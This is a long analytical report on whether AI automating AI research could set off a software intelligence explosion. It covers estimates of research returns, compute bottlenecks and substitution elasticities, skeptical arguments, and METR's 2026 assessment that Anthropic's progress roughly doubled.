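The main objection to estimates of r is that they come from a short period in which companies added staff and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without many more chips. As a rough correction, Ho and Whitfill suggest that if computation accounts for two-thirds of the effect of research input, AI researchers on fixed hardware would get only a third of the measured returns. The estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates would also be below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that the loop could fade whatever the value of r if experiments are indispensable.

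More chips may also have made good ideas easier to find, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If research input tripled each year, r would be about 0.8 for large models and 0.4 for small ones. In the extreme case, AI researchers could invent many better algorithms and gain almost nothing until their company had enough chips to use them.

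One reply is that researchers found methods suited to large scales because they were looking for them. A company that expects to have ten times as many chips has little reason to search for an algorithm that works best on the chips it has now. If the number of chips stopped growing, AI researchers could look for such algorithms. Nobody knows how many they would find, because no leading company has spent years improving its software on fixed hardware.

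Another answer to the objection, from Davidson, is that the most important experiments are about as large as a leading model's training run. Those runs grew along with the supply of chips, so companies could not do more of these experiments than before. If so, rising computation explains less of past progress than the total number of chips suggests. Davidson still lowered the estimate of r to about 3 to account for rising computation, and thought it should fall further because researchers would no longer reach new hardware scales, where there are easy discoveries to make. Davidson's later paper with Houlden uses a central value of 1.2.

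The data could also be biased in the opposite direction. Ho and Whitfill point out that AI companies use ideas from universities and other fields. Language models, for example, use a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Research input has probably grown more slowly outside the companies than inside them, so counting outside research would reduce the growth of total input and raise the estimate of r. The correction is reasonable, but it is unclear which outside research to include, and the correction would have to be large to cancel a threefold reduction for fixed chips.

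The equation itself also has problems. Dividing one growth rate by another gives r only if efficiency has been improving at a steady pace, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have sped up that improvement. Jones designed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a sudden, enormous increase in researchers would produce almost instant progress. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

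The standard equation also describes AI researchers becoming more numerous, whereas most people who worry about an intelligence explosion imagine them becoming smarter. Ord regards the standard model as a lower bound, because AI systems could work on intelligence as well as efficiency. If the rest of the model is right, it does give a lower bound on what they could achieve, but this doesn't correct an estimate of r that is too high. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether leaving out intelligence makes the model too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI progress. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than additional ones, but intelligence may also be harder to improve than efficiency.

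They would rather run experiments than analyze the existing data further. A company could randomly assign research teams different computing budgets and compare how much each team improves its software. It could also test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. The second experiment would be more useful for predicting a takeoff, but only a few companies have enough chips to run it at the largest scale.

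### A limit on software gains

An r above 1 produces a large takeoff only if software has a lot of room to improve. There must be some limit to how much useful work a chip can do, however good its software. Davidson and Houlden make the distance to that limit one of the main parameters of their simulation, which holds the number of chips constant. Davidson also built a simpler model, which Lifland and colleagues used as one source for their dates.

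How much r matters depends on how far away the limit is. In the worked example, if the limit were five doublings away, software would reach it only about eight months sooner with an r of 1.2 than with an r of 0.8. If the limit were twenty doublings away, reaching it would take less than two years with the higher value and about twenty-five years with the lower one. Someone who expects a low limit therefore need not worry much about the exact value of r, since even a strong acceleration would end after a 32-fold gain.

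These times assume that growth follows the equation all the way to the limit. Growth would probably slow earlier, as the remaining improvements became rarer. Progress would then follow an S-shaped curve, with r effectively falling below 1 on the way up. Even a correct measurement of r from the early part of the curve could fail to predict the slowdown.

Different parts of the software may also have different limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

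AI could therefore briefly speed up progress by improving the parts that are easiest to test. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computation, and AI eliminates nearly all the computation used by one of them. Training would then need about half as much computation, so overall efficiency would roughly double. Further work on that process would achieve almost nothing, and progress would slow unless AI could also improve the other one.

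## Whether computing power and other limits would hold it back

Jones's growth equation has a single research input, and the case for an intelligence explosion assumes that AI can supply all of it. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company's number of researchers grew a thousandfold overnight, it would still have the same data centres, and most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting to run experiments. This is probably the strongest objection to a takeoff driven by software alone, because it would apply even if AI could do every part of a researcher's job.

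### Researchers and chips as separate inputs

Economists describe the problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. Let L be research labor, human or AI, and let K be the computing power available for experiments. The Cobb–Douglas function, a common and simple choice, combines them into the research input R:

R = K^(1−a) × L^a

The exponent a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much labor matters. If the stock of chips stays fixed, a thousandfold rise in labor multiplies research input by 1,000^a. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for research in general, because labor accounts for about 70 percent of American spending on research and development. Research input would then rise 126-fold. AI companies spend a much larger share of their money on computation. If a is one-third, which matches the weight that Ho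 and Whitfill gave to computation, research input rises only tenfold.

In the Cobb–Douglas function, extra labor can always make up for missing chips, though it takes more and more of it. A more general function leaves this open:

R = [(1−a) × K^s + a × L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, labor and chips are substitutes, and enough labor could compensate for any shortage of chips. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function. When σ is below 1, labor and chips are complements, and the scarcer one sets a ceiling on research however much the other grows. The table gives the results for a fixed stock of chips and equal weights on both inputs.

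| σ | Research input after a 1,000-fold rise in labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | None |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, derives the conditions under which growth would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If chips and labor are substitutes, r, the returns to research, must exceed 1. In the Cobb–Douglas case, r times a, the exponent on labor, must exceed 1, so an a of one-third would require an r above 3, which is higher than most estimates. If chips and labor are complements, growth would keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

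These conditions are about growth without end, but a takeoff needs only a very large gain, so how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1. With σ at 0.9, the ceiling of 512 is so high that a company might not notice it for years. With σ at 0.5, a thousand times as much labor only doubles research input.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined a company with 100,000 times its usual research labor. He thought effective compute could then grow by a factor of 100,000 or more in a year, whereas better algorithms had been raising it by a factor of about three a year. On a logarithmic scale, the growth he forecast is ten times as fast. In the Cobb–Douglas function, 100,000 times the labor produces ten times the research if a is only 0.2. In the general function with equal weights,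 σ has to be about 0.8 or higher. Both thresholds would be higher if they accounted for duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Even so, his forecast could hold under a moderate shortage of chips, though not a severe one.

### What the companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that spends efficiently buys more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and a larger shift means that one input can more easily replace the other. If wages double relative to the price of computation and σ is 2.58, for example, computing power per employee should rise about sixfold.

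They found that value in their baseline version, which measures chips by raw computing power. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, so chips and labor looked like good substitutes.

Their alternative version counts experiments close to the size of a leading model's training run. Leading models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages, even though computation became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computation, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

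The two versions disagree because they use different prices for the same purchases. In one, companies bought more as the price fell, and in the other, they kept buying as the price rose.

There are good reasons to doubt both estimates. Taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. The baseline estimate also dropped from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

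The data behind the alternative version are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Their paper is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for the answer itself. Also, no company in the data came close to increasing its labor a thousandfold with a fixed stock of chips.

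### Getting more research from the same chips

People who expect a takeoff anyway reply that clever researchers would need less computing power, partly because they could run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test takes. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed saving of this kind doesn't affect whether growth runs away. To affect that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. A one-off saving could still greatly help a company that wanted a few years of progress in a few months.

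AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, always picking the right one would cut the number of chips needed to a twentieth, but no further. Models' weak results on *TASTE* suggest that they were still far from this in August 2026.

Better algorithms would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. But an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for experiments also halves the amount needed to train the leading model. If the company uses the savings to train a more capable model, experiments on models near that level will need as much computing power as before.

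A company could instead use more of its chips for research. If it has three chips training its leading model for every chip doing research, it can run a third of a frontier-sized experiment for each training run. Reversing the ratio would allow three, a ninefold increase, but the leading model would train on a third as many chips. Again, the company could do this only once.

Each copy of an AI researcher needs chips to run, so Cunningham and colleagues list the computing power for running AI researchers as a possible bottleneck separate from experiments. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to split them between the two. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, and including them would presumably lower the 49 percent of simulations in which both conditions for an explosion held.

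A shortage of chips would probably slow a software takeoff considerably, but it would stop one only if σ were far below 1 and the savings were small. Smaller tests, better choices and a different division of chips could each multiply research several times over, which might be enough for a burst of very fast progress. The case that they could keep progress accelerating indefinitely is much weaker. Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a July 2026 METR note that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming.

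### Ramez Naam's case against a runaway

On September 27, 2026, Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for correctly forecasting cheap solar power early on, made a broader skeptical case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself and was superhuman in some narrow fields, and he expected very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he calculated from the best data available that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

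He first argues that real research is harder for AI than tests suggest, and later evidence has mostly supported him. On November 21, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with task lengths extrapolated from public tests. For September 1, the extrapolation gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That was 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the estimate for Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

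Eighty percent is a demanding standard, however. An agent that fails about half the time, as OpenAI's did on research tasks of two to four hours, can still be valuable if its failures are easy to spot. Some critics also told Naam that real work includes impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks had no solution, no system could complete more than 80 percent. These points explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of more than a hundred.

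Naam next argues that impressive gains in AI ability bring sharply diminishing returns. Each improvement should speed up research less than the last, partly because AI does only pieces of the work. Noah Smith, the economist whose blog published Naam's essay, reviewed the debate two months later in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). He cites an analysis that points the same way, by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress had required more research spending than the one before. They concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

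This is good evidence that β in the growth equation is above zero, but a positive β does not by itself make growth fade.

The claim that there was no sign of acceleration has held up worst. Garicano and Imas found that AI progress had sped up, and METR reported in November that AI had probably caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Patel opens his case for superintelligence by 2030 with METR's finding. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report, so outsiders cannot check it. That is a fair objection to how far the finding can be trusted, but Naam can no longer say that nobody has seen any acceleration.

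Several of Naam's remaining steps concern resources. He argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more of them, and that companies may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. The first claim describes the past decade well. If the second is also right, AI could take over more and more research while progress continued at its usual speed, without a takeoff. METR's finding is evidence against this, but only from one company over a short period.

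The case rests mainly on the calculation of the loop's strength, which is very sensitive to how productive AI has made researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop was too weak by less than a factor of two, based on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold gain in productivity. On the same scale, a loop five to ten times too weak would mean that AI had made the engineers only about 1.25 to 1.6 times as productive. That range isn't absurd, since engineers may well exaggerate. But if AI had even doubled their productivity, the loop would be somewhat stronger than Naam thinks.

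Naam's evidence is much stronger against a takeoff that is already under way than against one by 2030. While people still do part of every project, they slow down the rest, so the loop will look weak no matter how strong it might become once AI does everything. Someone who expects a takeoff in 2029 would therefore also expect weak results in 2026. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

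### The time it takes to train a model

AI researchers may think quickly, but a long training run takes the same time whoever designed it. Patel, whom Smith quotes, says AI already works at about ten times human speed. If a new generation of models takes three months to prepare and three months to train, working ten times as fast would cut the preparation to about nine days, but the whole cycle would still last more than three months. Between the start of 2028 and the end of 2029, a company could complete seven generations instead of four.

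A company could shorten the training run by training a less capable model, or by using a better algorithm to save time rather than to increase ability. It could also improve its AI without a full training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, as a possible source of rapid gains. None of this brings the length of the cycle close to zero, which Ord shows is necessary for a mathematical singularity. Training time therefore slows a takeoff and rules out a jump from ordinary to vastly superhuman AI in a weekend.

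Longer delays could matter more for a forecast with a date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a fixed lag of a few years between extra research effort and the resulting technological progress. Such a lag would postpone an acceleration without cancelling it, but a three-year delay would be enough to make a forecast of 2030 wrong.

### Data and contact with the physical world

Models learn from data, and more researchers do not automatically produce more of it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a shortage of data could slow recursive self-improvement even if AI ran the whole process of building models. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims such as "good judgment" into training tasks that a model cannot pass by cheating.

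Patel accepts that data matters a great deal. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study he paid for, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic data (text that AI writes for training). AI that could do machine-learning research could also do this work.

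The study is a good answer to the fear that AI will run out of text, but a weaker one to Wu, because public collections of text reveal little about the tasks that companies design for later stages of training. Patel suggests some goals that would be hard to fake, such as learning an unfamiliar video game quickly or solving open problems in mathematics. He also argues that good learning methods tend to spread, as the transformer did from translation to images and much else.

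Games and mathematics still have an advantage because a computer can produce the feedback. A chemist has to wait for a reaction, and a doctor may wait years to find out whether a treatment worked. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so slow feedback from the physical world would not prevent a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it could delay the next step, AI that beats experts at virtually everything. Patel notes that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't edit his videos, so an AI can be much better at mathematics than at other work done on a screen. A lack of data is therefore more likely to slow the later part of a takeoff, and make it uneven, than to prevent the takeoff from starting.

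### Chips, electricity and money to 2030

The stock of chips will grow. In August 2026 Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026). According to Xu Chao's account of the interview for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Dylan Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have more than 5 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026 and more than 50 by 2028. New chips were also doing three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If capacity rose tenfold and efficiency only threefold, each company would have thirty times the computing power it had two years earlier.

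With growth like that, research could speed up even if σ were zero, since companies could run thirty times as many experiments of a given size. But the forecast is extremely ambitious. The two companies together would have more than 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity use. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, and AI can't speed that up much by writing better code.

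Part of the growth would also come from taking share from other buyers. Dylan Patel expected the two companies' share of the world's new computing power to rise from about a third in 2026 to between 70 and 80 percent in 2028. After that, they would have little share left to gain and could grow no faster than the chip industry. If AI has not automated AI research by then, computing power could rise more slowly just before 2030 than before 2028.

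AI might eventually help make the chips it runs on. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a loop in which more chips run more AI workers, whose earnings buy more chips and whose work helps produce them. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does a skilled worker's job might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. This loop needs factories and machinery, so it would be slower than one that improves only software, but it could restart a takeoff that had stalled for lack of chips.

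Technology companies would have to pay for the expansion before those earnings arrive. Dylan Patel's model projects about $11 trillion of AI-related capital spending between 2024 and 2029. The companies' own cash flow would cover about $6 trillion, and they would have to borrow the other $5 trillion or more. He thought they could afford it, because Anthropic was already earning about $50 million for each megawatt of computing, against a basic cost of $10 million to $15 million. Large companies that used to borrow at 5 or 6 percent might be willing to pay 8 percent or more, which would raise borrowing costs for everyone else.

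But the plan relies on customers' payments to reassure lenders, and Xu reports that the AI companies were moving new computing power away from customers and towards research on their next models. The companies expected self-improvement to pay better than selling access. A company that gave most of its chips to research would be asking investors to wait for an intelligence explosion to repay them. If investors lost patience in 2027 or 2028, construction would slow and the start of a takeoff could slip past 2030. A financial crisis would do much less to stop a software takeoff that had already begun, because existing data centres would keep running.

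## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

If AI is starting to improve itself, progress inside the AI companies should be getting faster. On November 5, 2026, the outside group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. A month earlier, Google had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI research. METR's estimate is probably the best available, but much of the evidence behind it is secret.

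### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not ask to try them.

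The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI trends, could not get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, his best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025, and could date an unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it.

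A linear rise in the index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in what models can do. If the index's yearly rise used to correspond to a fourfold increase in METR's time horizon, doubling that rise would correspond to a sixteenfold increase.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
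| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment of Anthropic | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

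METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when it covers all developers' models. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this judgment partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

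METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

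### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw but could not describe important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state which conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

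Readers can partly check the doubling because METR published a graph of the AECI scores, which other people have redrawn. METR called the 80 percent figure a guess, and its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't check it or tell whether 50 percent would have fitted the evidence almost as well. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

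*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that is important for a takeoff by 2030. But Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it had criticized Anthropic publicly before. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and it admitted that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

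### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

A doubling of the rate of progress has consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in the version that took effect in July. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

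In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

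METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

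The AECI data cannot settle this, because the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, which includes values on both sides of two. The answer also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR used a nineteen-month average that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. Recent progress would be less than double a faster baseline.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

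Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

Her argument starts from the two sources of effective compute, which are more training computation and better algorithms. She assumes that training computation kept growing at its old rate, as METR's finding suggests. Better algorithms must then supply all of the extra progress. Let m be the overall speed-up and s the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. Then

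speed-up of algorithmic progress = 1 + (m − 1)/s

If overall AI progress is twice as fast as before (m = 2), algorithmic progress must be 3 times as fast if algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, but she widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

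Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labor. Cotra gives the two equal weight in the Cobb–Douglas function (a = 1/2) and assumes that the computing power available for experiments has followed its old trend. Research input then grows with the square root of labor, so algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires a labor uplift of 4 to 9.

Cotra's last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. After months of fast progress, researchers have used up the easy ideas sooner, while hiring has continued at about its usual rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new pace. This leads Cotra to raise her estimate to about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

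METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up factor of 1.3 or 3. The table shows the results of applying all but the last of the same steps to those figures, assuming that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labor uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 times |
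| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 times |

So METR's uncertainty gives a range of about 2 to 25, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. If progress has doubled but AI caused only 80 percent of the increase, the uplift needed is between 4.8 and 6.8.

Accounting for ideas getting harder to find can greatly increase the labor uplift needed to explain a given acceleration. In this example, λ and β in the growth equation are both 1, and software efficiency used to triple each year. If algorithmic progress doubles in pace, the labor uplift must be 4 at the start, 7 after three months and 12 after six. At 2.5 times the old pace, the uplift must be about 6, 14 and 32 at those same points. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits only if the acceleration is fairly recent or ideas get harder to find more slowly than the example assumes.

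The estimated uplift also depends on assumptions about computing power. If labor has a weight of one-third instead of one-half, the uplift is the cube of the algorithmic speed-up, or 8 to 27 instead of 4 to 9. If Anthropic doubled the computing power for experiments relative to its old trend, the equal-weights estimate falls by half. If chips and labor are poor substitutes, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labor could raise research input more than twofold, so AI could not have made algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast by saving labor alone.

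A tenfold uplift is a very strong claim. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doing everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. This is more than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. The calculation links this uplift to the claim that AI doubled Anthropic's pace without establishing either, so someone who finds the uplift implausible for October 2026 has a reason to doubt the doubling.

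### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about this size. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster the company's best internal model made their own work, and the average in October was about 12 times. Cotra thinks this matches her estimate surprisingly well. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR has good reasons to be wary of such reports. Its trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 20 percent slower, and Todd cites METR research in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing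 answer as a "no".

Even an accurate report of how much AI speeds up work can overstate how much it helps. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished how quickly people finish tasks from how valuable the results are. For example, a researcher who uses AI to make twenty charts in the time that two used to take makes charts ten times as fast, but may have needed only two.

The 20 percent slowdown is out of date. METR began a new trial in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps.

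Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, if each line of code is as good as before. Others at METR disagreed. On Cotra's assumptions, and ignoring that new ideas become harder to find, a labor uplift of 2 would make overall progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

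In the spring, outside estimates of the productivity gain from AI were much lower than staff reports. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a new and apparently much larger model. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that a gain this large would make the company's AI tools as useful to it as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI, which the post called very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the true gain was about 1.6 times, which Todd translated into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

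If staff still exaggerated as much in October as Greenblatt thought they had in the spring, their figure of 12 would mean a true uplift of about 5. On Cotra's assumptions, and again ignoring that ideas get harder to find, that would make overall progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. This is close enough to METR's estimate that METR could be right even if staff were exaggerating a lot. But the true uplift would then have tripled in about half a year, though some of that apparent rise may be because Greenblatt's estimate was too low.

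### Other explanations for the faster progress

The case for acceleration is weaker when based on public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only those models could argue that Mythos was a single jump in otherwise steady progress. Todd thought in May that Anthropic might have brought future progress forward with an unusually large training run, at a pace it could not sustain. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large.

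Unreleased models' scores make it harder to explain the whole change as one jump, but they don't show that the jump was unimportant. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. The data fit quite well if Mythos caused a jump and progress then continued at 1.63 times the earlier pace. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the earlier pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that earlier pace only recently, but also notes that the error bars are very large.

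Another LessWrong post, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation in which AI agents contribute little. On the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic did not speed up then, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning about a year after OpenAI did.

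METR's view is partly compatible with this, since it gives factors other than AI a large role in late 2025. For AI to be the main cause a year later, the boost from those factors must have faded while AI took its place. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence if AI replaced the boost at just the rate needed to keep scores rising along a nearly straight line. OpenAI's faster pace also seems to have lasted without such a replacement. The public evidence does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, though METR may have seen evidence that does.

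Future models should help decide between the explanations. If AI is the main cause, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating as its models improve, and OpenAI's should speed up a second time. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning, its progress should settle at the new pace, which would still be very fast but would not be the start of a self-reinforcing loop.

### Google's report and a count of discoveries

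Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. The end-to-end measure matters because faster coding need not produce better models sooner.

Koray Kavukcuoglu said in his November 29 interview that self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's gains, which does not strictly contradict the October report. AI might be doing much of the work needed to keep up the old pace as ideas get harder to find. Google's research may also have sped up after the period the report covered. The News International connected self-improvement with Google's faster launch schedule, but a company can launch models more often without improving them faster if each improvement is smaller. An interview is also a weaker source than a formal assessment,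 although Google assessed itself and had no outside team like METR's to review its data.

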